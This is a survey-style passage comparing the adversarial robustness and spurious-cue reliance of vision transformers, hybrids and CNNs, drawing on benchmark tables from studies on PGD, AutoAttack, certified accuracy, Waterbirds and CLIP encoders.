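The table gives the accuracy of plain and hybrid models in per cent. The last two columns come from the filtered attack, which adds only the low-frequency or high-frequency part of a perturbation to the photograph.

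| Model | Clean | PGD, radius 0.001 | AutoAttack, radius 0.001 | Low-frequency part, radius 0.01 | High-frequency part, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 40.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 77.7 | 48.9 | 30.2 | – | – |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 37.1 | 12.9 | 75.8 | 3.1 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 47.7 | 20.8 | 77.7 | 8.2 |

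A hybrid vision transformer that takes ResNet features as input is 8.3 percentage points more accurate on clean images than one that takes raw patches, but 12.1 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Under PGD it is only 3.4 points less accurate, a gap that could be due to chance with 1,000 images, so the evidence that the hybrid is less robust comes from AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

The front end probably doesn't explain the whole 8.3-point gain in clean accuracy. Yuan and colleagues reported 79.8 per cent for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, so 75.7 per cent is a low baseline for the pre-trained ViT-B/16. Differences between the released models, or in how the researchers prepared the images, may explain part of the gain.

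In the filtered attack, the high-frequency part of the perturbation lowers the hybrid's accuracy by 77 points, compared with 42 for ViT-B/16, while the low-frequency part lowers it by 5 points, compared with 20. The hybrid's drops are both within three points of those for ConvNeXt-S, a pure CNN. Both T2T models also show this shift toward high-frequency vulnerability.

This is the best evidence that the added modules make a ViT depend more on fine patterns. It is weaker evidence that they protect against low-frequency changes, because PGD may have put little energy into low frequencies when high-frequency changes worked so well against the hybrids.

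Shao and colleagues found T2T-ViT-14 18.3 points less robust than ViT-S/16 under PGD and 35.2 points less robust under AutoAttack. But ViT-S/16 has more than twice as many parameters and had extra pre-training on 14 million images. DeiT-S/16 is a closer match because, like T2T-ViT-14, it has 22 million parameters and 384-dimensional tokens and was trained only on ImageNet.

Compared with DeiT-S/16, T2T-ViT-14 has 2.4 points higher clean accuracy, but its accuracy is 11.8 points lower under PGD and 17.3 points lower under AutoAttack. This AutoAttack gap is about half the original one, but still far too large to be due to chance. The two models still differ in depth (14 layers, not counting the module itself, versus 12) and in training details.

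### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy, which rests on the model's answers to many noisy and then denoised copies of an image, does not depend on the strength of an attack. Let p_A be the share of copies that receive the most common answer and p_B the share that receive the runner-up. If σ is the strength of the noise, then with high probability no change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

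can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance from the centre of the bell curve, so a clearer lead gives a larger R. With the σ of 0.25 that Shao and colleagues used, shares of 90 and 10 per cent give an R of 0.32.

R measures the straight-line distance between two images, whereas the radius of PGD limits the change to each pixel value separately. Changing all 150,528 pixel values by 0.001 moves the image a distance of 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.39. A certificate for 0.4 therefore covers every change that PGD or AutoAttack could make at a radius of 0.001.

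At this distance, certified accuracy was 49.5 per cent for DeiT-S/16 and 33.5 per cent for T2T-ViT-14. The 16-point gap is close to the gap under AutoAttack, so it is unlikely that the AutoAttack gap arose only because that attack is more effective against T2T models. The certificate applies to the model together with its noise and denoiser, which act as a defence, so T2T-ViT-14's certified accuracy can exceed the 12.9 per cent it scores on its own under AutoAttack.

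T2T-ViT-14 did worse than a ResNet-50 at the smallest distance, 0.1 (40.4 against 45.8 per cent), about the same at 0.3, and better at larger distances. Differences between the models' denoisers could explain gaps this small.

### More transformer layers

T2T-ViT-24 has ten more transformer layers than T2T-ViT-14 and is more robust. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 20.8 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent for the smaller model. Under the high-frequency part of a perturbation with a radius of 0.001, its accuracy is 58.3 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues concluded that hybrids become more robust as the proportion of transformer layers rises.

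But the larger model also has wider tokens, with 512 numbers instead of 384, and three times as many parameters. Their explanation does have some support, because size alone did not make plain ViTs more robust in the same tests. DeiT-B scored 20.4 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 30.2 for the smaller DeiT-S.

They also cited SEResNet-50, a CNN with a simple form of attention that rescales its feature maps. Under PGD it falls between the older CNNs and the T2T models, which fits their explanation. But ConvNeXt-S, which has no attention, does better under PGD than T2T-ViT-14. Under AutoAttack, SEResNet-50 scores 21.6 per cent, at least as much as either T2T model, although it has no transformer layers. The proportion of attention in a network is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness.

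### Weak and strong attacks

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about front ends in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*. They started from DeiT-Ti, a ViT with only 5.7 million parameters, and changed one component at a time, which is a better-controlled design than comparing released models.

Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount. They set that limit to one grey level and also ran five steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with the same limit. The last column gives mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

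| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| Convolutional front end | 73.6 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 69.2 |
| T2T front end | 74.9 | 25.4 | 4.7 | 69.6 |
| Attention only within local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 76.9 |
| Convolutions inside the MLP layers | 73.9 | 31.9 | 12.7 | 65.0 |

Mao and colleagues concluded from the FGSM results that capturing low-level features of patches makes a ViT more robust, and that T2T works best. Under PGD, however, T2T does worse than the unmodified model. Local windows, which Swin uses, appear to reduce robustness under FGSM but improve it under PGD.

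FGSM takes one full-sized step using the gradient at the original image. If the gradient changes quickly nearby, that step may miss the changes that would fool the model. PGD takes several steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it can easily fool some models that appear robust to FGSM.

Small models show the same reversal when the two studies are combined. Mao and colleagues used a version of T2T-ViT-14 with ordinary attention in its front end, which may differ slightly from the version in the 2021 comparison.

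| Attack | Radius | DeiT-S | T2T-ViT-14 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0039 | 40.7 | 40.9 | Mao and colleagues |
| PGD, 5 steps | 0.0039 | 16.7 | 11.4 | Mao and colleagues |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.001 | 48.9 | 37.1 | Shao and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 0.001 | 30.2 | 12.9 | Shao and colleagues |

In each study, T2T does worse under the stronger attack. Shao and colleagues also noticed that T2T modules made ViTs more robust to one-step attacks, so the two studies' results agree for the same attack. Base model size does not explain the conflict, because T2T lowers accuracy under PGD for both the tiny and the small model.

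The results for convolutions are harder to reconcile with the idea that local modules reduce robustness. The convolutional front end raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy slightly under both attacks. Convolutions inside the MLP layers are local modules, since they let neighbouring tokens exchange information in every layer, yet they doubled the model's accuracy under PGD and raised its clean accuracy.

Mao and colleagues then combined several changes in a model called RVT, including a convolutional front end and convolutions in the MLP layers. RVT-S has the same number of parameters as DeiT-S but was more accurate on clean images (81.7 against 79.9 per cent) and under PGD (26.2 against 16.7 per cent). Some of this improvement comes from averaging the final tokens instead of reading the label from one extra token. That change alone raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy under PGD from 6.2 to 12.0 per cent.

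Five-step PGD is still a fairly weak attack. The ResNet front end reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy only slightly under 40-step PGD but by 12 points under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack might also reverse the 0.6-point gain from the lighter convolutional front end. It would be less likely to reverse the much larger gain from convolutions in the MLP layers.

### Convolutional stems under adversarial training

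Singh and colleagues tested convolutional stems with adversarial training, using perturbations of up to 4/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain their results.

They also tested the models against two kinds of attack not used in training. The L2 attack limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images to 2. The L1 attack limits the total size of the changes to 75, so an attacker can alter a few pixels drastically, for example by switching 75 colour values from 0 to 1.

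| Model | First step | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patches | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | Convolutional stem | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B | Patches | 73.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 33.1 |
| ViT-B | Convolutional stem | 74.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 31.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patches | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional stem | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |

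The stem raised the small ViT's clean accuracy by 3.3 points and its robust accuracy by 4.1, so improving one need not reduce the other. It improved the small models' robustness to unfamiliar attacks even more. The Base model gained less and became slightly less robust to the L1 attack. Singh and colleagues left open why the stem helps so much against unfamiliar attacks.

The models with stems received extra training, which may have helped them in this comparison. All the models began adversarial training from weights already trained on ordinary images, but no such weights existed for the new stems. The researchers therefore added a randomly initialized stem to the pretrained patch-based models and trained them for another 100 epochs.

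That cannot be the whole explanation. In a simpler experiment, with both small ViTs trained from random weights for 50 epochs, the stem still raised clean accuracy from 61.5 to 62.8 per cent and robust accuracy from 31.8 to 34.4 per cent.

The comparison with ConvNeXt suggests that large patches are part of the problem. ConvNeXt normally starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and the stem added less than one point to its robust accuracy at 4/255. With 16 by 16 patches, the stem added 1.7 points after the full training and 1.8 points when training started from random weights.

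Another hybrid, XCiT-S12, which combines attention with convolutions, also outperformed a plain ViT. In Singh and colleagues' list of earlier models, it had a robust accuracy of 41.8 per cent and a clean accuracy of 72.3 per cent, compared with 37.9 and 66.8 per cent for a slightly smaller ViT-S from the same study.

The training method is thus the most likely reason convolutional front ends helped here but not in the 2021 comparison. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny change can erase. Adversarial training penalises reliance on those patterns, so a model that can represent more local detail has to use the details that survive an attack, such as the strong outline of an object.

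This explanation is still an inference, because the two comparisons also used different front ends. An attacker can exploit a deep network such as a ResNet-50 placed before the transformer, while a four-layer stem offers much less to exploit. Attacking the same ViT with a patch embedding and with a light stem, after ordinary and after adversarial training, would separate the effect of training from that of the front end.

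### Tokens appended or skipped for robustness

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, added extra tokens for a different purpose. They appended ten learned vectors to the input of DINOv2 and left the model's own weights unchanged. These vectors are the same for every image, so unlike the tokens from a T2T module, they hold no image detail.

Let r be the added vectors, x an image, x′ an attacked version of it and f the features that the model computes. Training adjusts r to maximise

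cos( f(r, x), f(x) ) + cos( f(r, x′), f(x) )

where cos equals 1 if two feature vectors point in the same direction. The first term keeps the features of unaltered images as they were. The second pulls the features of attacked images back towards those of the originals. Training on 1,600 images was enough.

For the Base version of DINOv2, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.9 to 46.4 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 83.4 to 83.1 per cent. However, Pulfer and colleagues computed the attacks on the original model, without the added tokens. The result shows that attacks on a public model often fail against a privately modified copy, but not that the copy would withstand an attack computed on itself. The 46.4 per cent is therefore not comparable with the AutoAttack scores of hybrids. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens and use them to build a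 stronger attack.

In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) let a model skip tokens instead of adding them. Their design imitates the eye, which sees detail only near the centre of its gaze. In each layer, two successive convolutions over the grid of tokens gather information from wider and wider neighbourhoods. A small module then selects the tokens that the layer will process, and the others pass through unchanged.

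They trained the model on 100 ImageNet classes with different targets for the share of tokens to keep. When the model keeps all tokens, the convolutions are its only important difference from DeiT-S. Every attack in the table has a radius of 8/255. APGD is one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack, and the momentum attack is a form of PGD that carries part of each step into the next.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | One step from a random start | APGD, 10 steps | Momentum attack, 10 steps |
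|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9 | 40.7 | 21.9 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| All tokens kept | 84.5 | 50.9 | 34.7 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Target of 50 per cent | 81.9 | 49.4 | 24.9 | 15.2 | 3.1 |
| Target of 20 per cent | 75.4 | 59.2 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 16.6 |

The convolutions raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points and accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack by 10.2 points. Under the ten-step attacks in the table, they made little difference, raising accuracy in some cases and lowering it in others. As with T2T, a gain against a single-step attack is weak evidence of robustness to stronger ones.

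Keeping fewer tokens appears to help much more, but the figures for the 20 per cent target give reason for doubt. A single step from a random start left 32.0 per cent of the images correctly classified, while ten steps of APGD left 46.7 per cent. Ten steps should cause at least as many errors as one, so APGD probably stalled.

The selection module is a plausible cause. It makes a yes-or-no choice for each token, so the attack has no gradient showing how changing a pixel would alter that choice. The momentum attack lowered accuracy further, to 16.6 per cent, still well above the 0.9 per cent of DeiT-S. An attack designed to manipulate the selection might lower accuracy even more.

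Akkaya and colleagues also tested a visible spurious cue. They gave every training image a colour tint that depended on its class, then measured accuracy on untinted images. Accuracy was 53.5 per cent for DeiT-S, 62.4 per cent for the model that kept all tokens, and 44.8 per cent for the one with a 20 per cent target. The improvement therefore came from the convolutions, and skipping tokens lowered accuracy.

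## Reliance on backgrounds and other visible spurious cues

The colour tint in Akkaya and colleagues' experiment and the water behind a waterbird are both visible spurious cues. Researchers can change such cues and count the resulting errors. These tests show that models pre-trained on more data usually rely less on the cue, but they give only weak evidence that transformers have an advantage over CNNs.

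### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, treat each image x as the product of two kinds of features:

x = ρ(z_inv, z_e)

The invariant features z_inv determine the label wherever the picture was taken, as webbed feet do for a waterbird. The environmental features z_e depend on the environment e, such as water or land, and ρ is the process that turns both into pixels. A correlation between e and the label y is spurious if it helps to predict y in the training data although e is no part of what makes the label correct. Each combination g = (y, e) is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

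worst-group accuracy = min over g of (share of test images in g classified correctly)

To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, about 95 per cent of the birds have the matching background.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
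| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that uses only the background classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95 per cent. It gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A model that uses only the bird and classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly looks worse by average accuracy, although its worst-group accuracy is far higher.

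The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the rare groups contain enough images to measure accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, so the background-only model would still average 95 per cent. Their pre-trained ResNet-50 averaged 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but had not learned enough from these exceptions to recognise new ones reliably.

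In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the spurious cue is gender, which is visible in the face itself. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond hair from dark hair on 162,770 images, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Its average accuracy was 94.8 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent. Ghosal and Li's CelebA scores are not comparable with these because their task was to recognise grey hair, and 80 per cent of the grey-haired people in their training data were men.

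### The effect of pre-training data

Ghosal and Li fine-tuned pre-trained models on Waterbirds, meaning they continued training them on the new task. The models had been pre-trained on either ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet, or ImageNet-21k, which has about 13 million photographs, ten times as many. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. DeiT-III is a later version of DeiT.

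| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 | 89.3 | – |
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 22 | 85.5 | – |
| ViT-Ti/16 | Transformer | 6 | 71.7 | – |
| DeiT-III-Base | Transformer | 86 | 82.5 | 69.6 |
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 87 | 87.5 | 61.7 |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer | 28 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| BiT-R50x3 | CNN | 211 | 80.5 | 60.3 |
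| BiT-R50x1 | CNN | 24 | 75.1 | 63.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 88 | 76.7 | 66.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 28 | 69.6 | 63.2 |

With the larger pre-training set, ViT-B/16 scored 8.8 points higher than BiT-R50x3, which has more than twice as many parameters. Scores varied by only one or two points across three runs, so chance does not explain the gap. On the grey-hair task, ViT-B/16 scored 94.1 per cent and BiT-R50x3 scored 89.8 per cent.

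The ranking of the families did not hold after pre-training on ImageNet-1k. Swin-Base lost 25.8 points and fell below ConvNeXt-B, which lost 10.6, while DeiT-III-Base stayed ahead of both. The larger model did better in every family after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, but the largest BiT did worse than the smallest after pre-training on ImageNet-1k. Without pre-training, the ViTs and BiTs fitted the training set perfectly but failed on almost every test image in their worst group.

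ImageNet-21k may help because of its finer labels as well as its larger number of images. It has about 21,000 classes instead of 1,000, which could train a model to use more detail from the object.

An earlier version of the study shows how much the choice of released model matters. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) tested the original DeiT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, and measured a worst-group accuracy of 44.6 per cent, compared with 60 to 65 per cent for the BiT models. They concluded that transformers were less robust than CNNs after pre-training on little data. DeiT-III-Base has nearly the same architecture as DeiT-B but scores 25 points higher. The published version concludes only that both families have limited robustness in this setting.

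### Swapped backgrounds, frozen features and rare examples

Ghosal and Li ran several further experiments to find out where the ViTs' advantage comes from. In one, they pasted the same bird onto a water background and a land background, making 11,788 pairs, and measured

consistency = (correctly classified images whose partner gets the same label) ÷ (correctly classified images)

Consistency is zero for a model that relies only on the background, but 100 per cent for a model that always answers "landbird", so the measure is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

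ViT-B/16 reached 93.9 per cent consistency, and the 2022 version lists 92.9 per cent for BiT-R50x3. The gap between the models is therefore one point on this measure, compared with 8.8 points in worst-group accuracy. Consistency averages over all birds, most of which are landbirds, so it can hide a weakness confined to waterbirds on land. The bird collection contains 11,788 photographs in total, so the pairs must include birds that the models saw in training.

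To test whether pre-training alone provides the robustness, Ghosal and Li kept all the pre-trained weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the features. The two best models, ViT-B/16 and BiT-R50x3, both had a worst-group accuracy of 68.3 per cent, so the ViT's lead over the BiT appears only when fine-tuning can change the whole network. The smaller ViT-S/16 fell to 35.9 per cent, while the smallest BiT still reached 62.1 per cent. Part of that difference probably comes from feature width, since the classifier receives 384 numbers per image from ViT-S/16 and 2,048 from the BiT.

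Ghosal and Li's explanation is that ViTs generalise better from the few training images that contradict the correlation. To test it, they removed increasing shares of the images of waterbirds on land and fine-tuned ViT-S/16 and BiT-R50x1 on the rest. Both models got worse, but BiT declined faster and was close to guessing when 90 per cent of these images had been removed, leaving about five.

They also shrank the whole training set while keeping its proportions. With a tenth of the images, again including five waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.5 to 60.6 per cent for DeiT-III-Base and from 80.5 to 52.2 per cent for BiT-R50x3. The transformer made better use of scarce exceptions in both experiments, but its accuracy still depended on them.

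Finally, the researchers used attention rollout to examine where the models attend. This method multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each patch draws on every other patch. In the example images for ViT-B/16, patches across the image attended most to the beak, claws and feathers, even when a waterbird stood on land. In those for ViT-Ti/16, patches attended most to the background when it did not match the bird.

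The maps agree with the scores, but they do not show that self-attention causes the robustness. ViT-Ti/16 also has self-attention but relied on the background. The 2022 version reported that restricting attention to local areas sharply reduced robustness. Yet Swin-Base, which restricts attention to small windows, did better than DeiT-III-Base after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

### Architecture or fine-tuning

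Because the ViT's lead appears during fine-tuning, differences in the fine-tuning settings are a serious confound. Ghosal and Li used an initial learning rate (which scales the weight updates) of 0.03 for the ViTs and 0.003 for the BiTs. They enlarged the ViTs' images to 384 by 384 pixels and gave the two families different training schedules.

The length of training also matters. During fine-tuning, ViT-S/16's average accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes through the data, but its accuracy on the rare groups kept rising until about the fiftieth. The BiTs trained for 500 steps of 512 images, or about 53 passes, so their training probably did not stop too early. A learning rate ten times smaller could still have left them closer to their pre-trained state, in which the largest BiT and ViT-B/16 were equally robust.

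Augmentation during fine-tuning can change accuracy by more than the gap between the model families. The next table shows this with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. Mixup blends two training images, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen alterations.

| Augmentation added | DeiT-III-Small | BiT-R50x1 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the default | 76.2 | 75.1 |
| Mixup | 79.6 | 62.8 |
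| CutMix | 77.6 | 40.8 |
| RandAugment | 81.2 | 78.7 |

CutMix helps the transformer slightly but lowers the CNN's score by 34 points, so training both families with the same recipe would not be a fair comparison either. A fair comparison would tune each model separately on a validation set and report its best worst-group accuracy.

The training objective can matter just as much. Sagawa and colleagues raised their ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 86.0 per cent by minimising the error of the worst group and stopping early, though average accuracy fell by four points. This method requires knowing the group of every training image, but with it a CNN can avoid most of the problem without changing its architecture.

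Architectural changes designed for other kinds of robustness brought no clear benefit. RVT, the transformer that Mao and colleagues built to withstand corruption and attacks, had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5 per cent for the Base version and 67.8 per cent for the Small. Both were pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. Other models with that pre-training did about as well, including ConvNeXt-S at 67.6 per cent, so RVT's low scores reflect its pre-training data as much as its design.

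### Why resisting perturbations is a different property

A model can be robust to small perturbations because it relies on a spurious cue. Suppose the background has an average brightness of 120 grey levels in every water scene and 80 in every forest scene. A classifier that uses only this average, and predicts "waterbird" when it is above 100, would withstand any attack that changes each pixel by at most eight levels, because the average would also change by at most eight. On Waterbirds, this classifier would have an average accuracy of 95 per cent with or without the attack, but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

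A model can also be relatively robust to spurious cues but vulnerable to adversarial attacks. ViT-B/16 did best in Ghosal and Li's comparison, although PGD can reduce a model of that design to almost zero accuracy. A new background, unlike a PGD attack, changes many pixels by large amounts and breaks a relationship that the model learned in training.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can even increase reliance on spurious cues. They analysed a linear model that predicts a number from "core" features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with them. If θ is the list of the model's weights and σ² its mean squared error on unaltered data, its error under attack is

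c₂·σ² + (c₁·σ + ε·‖θ‖_q)²

where c₁ is about 0.80, c₂ is about 0.36 and ε is the radius. The norm ‖θ‖_q depends on the attack. If the attack limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, it is the square root of the sum of squared weights. If the attack limits the change to each value, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in training. A weight of 1 on the core feature then gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each. If the attacker's changes are limited in ℓ2 norm, splitting the weight lowers the relevant weight norm from 1 to 0.71, so adversarial training favours using both features. If the change to each value is limited separately (an ℓ∞ limit), the relevant norm is 1 either way, so splitting the weight has no advantage. But if the spurious feature is always twice as large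 as the core feature, a weight of 0.5 on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions and halves the norm under either limit. Adversarial training then favours the spurious feature because the attacker's limited changes are small compared with it.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained models on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds, and found that these models relied on backgrounds more than models with standard training did. The effect was stronger when training limited the straight-line (ℓ2) size of perturbations, as their theory predicts. Their summary results average ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, so they are evidence about CNNs, and the theory covers only linear models.

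*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) also found that adversarial training makes ResNets less sensitive to the object relative to the background. As noise increased, transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object, while ResNets did not. This suggests that transformers adapt to degraded images, but it does not show whether they learn fewer spurious correlations.

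The trade-off does not always hold. In a more recent theoretical study, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyzed linear classifiers on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature. Training on perturbations with a limit on the change to each input value reduced reliance on the spurious feature when its correlation with the label was moderate, or when the correlation was very strong but the core feature was easy to learn. Adversarial training can therefore increase or decrease reliance on spurious features, and robust accuracy cannot substitute for worst-group accuracy.

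### Encoders trained on images and captions

Pre-training on 13 million images helps substantially, but tests from 2025 and 2026 show that models trained on far larger collections still rely on spurious cues. Most of these tests concern CLIP and related models, such as SigLIP, which are trained by comparing images with matching and non-matching captions.

*LeVLJEPA* (2026) introduces a training method that needs no non-matching captions and compares it with SigLIP's method and with InfoNCE, the training objective of CLIP. All three encoders were ViT-B/16 models trained on the same image–caption data. The researchers froze the encoders, trained a linear classifier on ordinary images from ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, and then tested it on images with the objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

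| Training method | Original images | Background from same class | Background from random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 |
| SigLIP | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 |

Pasting an object onto a background from its own class lowers accuracy by six or seven points, since it leaves visible edges and odd combinations. The further drop with a random background is a better measure of reliance on the background. That drop is 12.1 points for InfoNCE, 11.1 for SigLIP and 11.3 for LeVLJEPA. LeVLJEPA is no less dependent on backgrounds than SigLIP by this measure, although it has the highest accuracy in every column.

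Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object to using accuracy alone, because a model can fail on an unusual background for reasons other than reliance on the background. They used an image-editing model to place objects from each of 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene, producing 33,000 images. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these than on the originals.

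To find the cause of each error, they grouped the image's patches by similarity, blocked attention to one group at a time and measured how much this weakened the match between the image and the predicted label. They counted an error as background-driven if the influential patches lay mostly outside the object. Only 15.6 per cent of the errors on the edited images were background-driven. Confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, was more common.

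The share rose sharply when the object was small. For a ViT-B/16 trained on the DataComp-1B dataset, it increased from 14.2 to 30.5 per cent, and for a ViT-B/32, which has larger patches of 32 by 32 pixels, from 23.6 to 50.7 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. However, in their results for OpenAI's original CLIP models at normal object size, the share is slightly higher with the smaller patches (15.6 per cent) than with the larger ones (14.0 per cent).

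Model size made little difference to the share of errors driven by backgrounds. Among three models trained on the same two billion images, this share was 16.9 per cent for the smallest and 17.8 per cent for the largest. The largest made slightly fewer errors overall, so both models made background-driven errors on just under 7 per cent of all images. Ghosal and Li found that larger models are more robust, but they fine-tuned their models on data with a strong correlation, while these three had no further training.

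The location of the cue also matters. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) ranked image patches by their similarity to text. Background patches ranked above the bird in all four groups of Waterbirds, whereas the face ranked above the background on CelebA. Removing the background could therefore help on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it cannot remove a cue that is part of the face.

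Special training can remove much of the reliance on backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) starts from the observation that CLIP-like encoders represent a picture roughly as the sum of one vector for the object and one for the background. Before applying the encoder to the real task, the researchers used synthetic images to train it to discard the background vector. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90 per cent, although the training and validation sets contained no bird on a mismatched background. Ghosal and Li's models depended on such examples, so the synthetic images evidently made up for their absence.

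### Cues located in tokens, concepts and attention heads

To measure worst-group accuracy, researchers must know the cue in advance and label every image for it. Several recent methods for finding unlabelled cues examine the internals of a trained ViT.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the fact that a ViT accepts any number of tokens. They remove one of the 196 tokens, run the model again and record the fall in its confidence in the correct class:

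Δₖ = (confidence with all tokens) − (confidence without token k)

Doing this for every token gives a map of influence. ImageNet supplies a box around the object in each picture, so the researchers could compare influence inside and outside the box. One index divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and another uses the maximum instead of the average. A value above 1 means that influence is greater outside the box.

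They tested three ViT-B/16 models on 26,317 images that all three classified correctly. One had ordinary supervised training, and the other two, DINO and MAE, were pretrained on unlabeled images and then fine-tuned.

| Index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average influence, outside ÷ inside | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Largest influence, outside ÷ inside | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings, so training changes this reliance even when the architecture stays the same. The maps also showed that watermarks influenced the answer. The index based on the largest influence was above 3 for correctly classified images of ping-pong balls and ice-hockey pucks in all three models.

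These high values may partly reflect object size. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single token, and the largest value among the other 195 tokens will usually exceed that token's value even if influence is random. The index therefore rises for small objects whether or not the model uses a spurious cue. Kang and colleagues also point out that some boxes miss part of the object. Removing single tokens detects reliance on a watermark better than reliance on a lake, because a lake fills many patches and removing one leaves most of it visible.

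They concluded that models rely more on irrelevant features when they misclassify images. The index based on the largest influence supports this, rising from 0.64 to 0.94 for the supervised model, but the average-based index does not, falling slightly from 0.54 to 0.51.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for cues in the model's learned weights. They train a second network to reproduce the output of a ViT's MLP layers from a dictionary of 6,144 "concepts", of which only about 35 may be active at once. People can interpret a concept by viewing the images that activate it most. The strength of the link from concept s to concept t is

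(how often s and t are active together) × (the connection between them in the second network's weights)

The links form what the researchers call a concept circuit. To check that the circuit reflects the real model, they replaced the ten most strongly linked concepts for a class with their average values. Across 50 classes, the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ViT fell from 70 to 44 per cent. Replacing random concepts lowered it only to 66 per cent.

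A concept is suspicious if it is strongly connected to a class but rarely appears with it in a broad collection of photographs. In an ImageNet ViT-B/16, this test flagged graffiti as a suspicious cue for freight cars and bird feeders as one for hummingbirds. Earlier research had found the same two cues by other means, which supports the method, but two classes are too few to estimate its false-positive rate.

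Chen and colleagues also removed cues from a CLIP ViT-B/32 whose linear classifier was trained on Waterbirds. They extracted one circuit from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They then neutralised the concepts found in only one circuit, since those found in both presumably describe the birds. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48 to 71 per cent, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98 to 95 per cent. Neutralising random concepts instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22 per cent, so the choice of concepts mattered.

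But they reported only these two groups. If the change simply made the model answer "waterbird" more often, the resulting errors would appear among landbirds on water, which they left out. Their method also captures mainly the MLP layers and reflects attention only indirectly.

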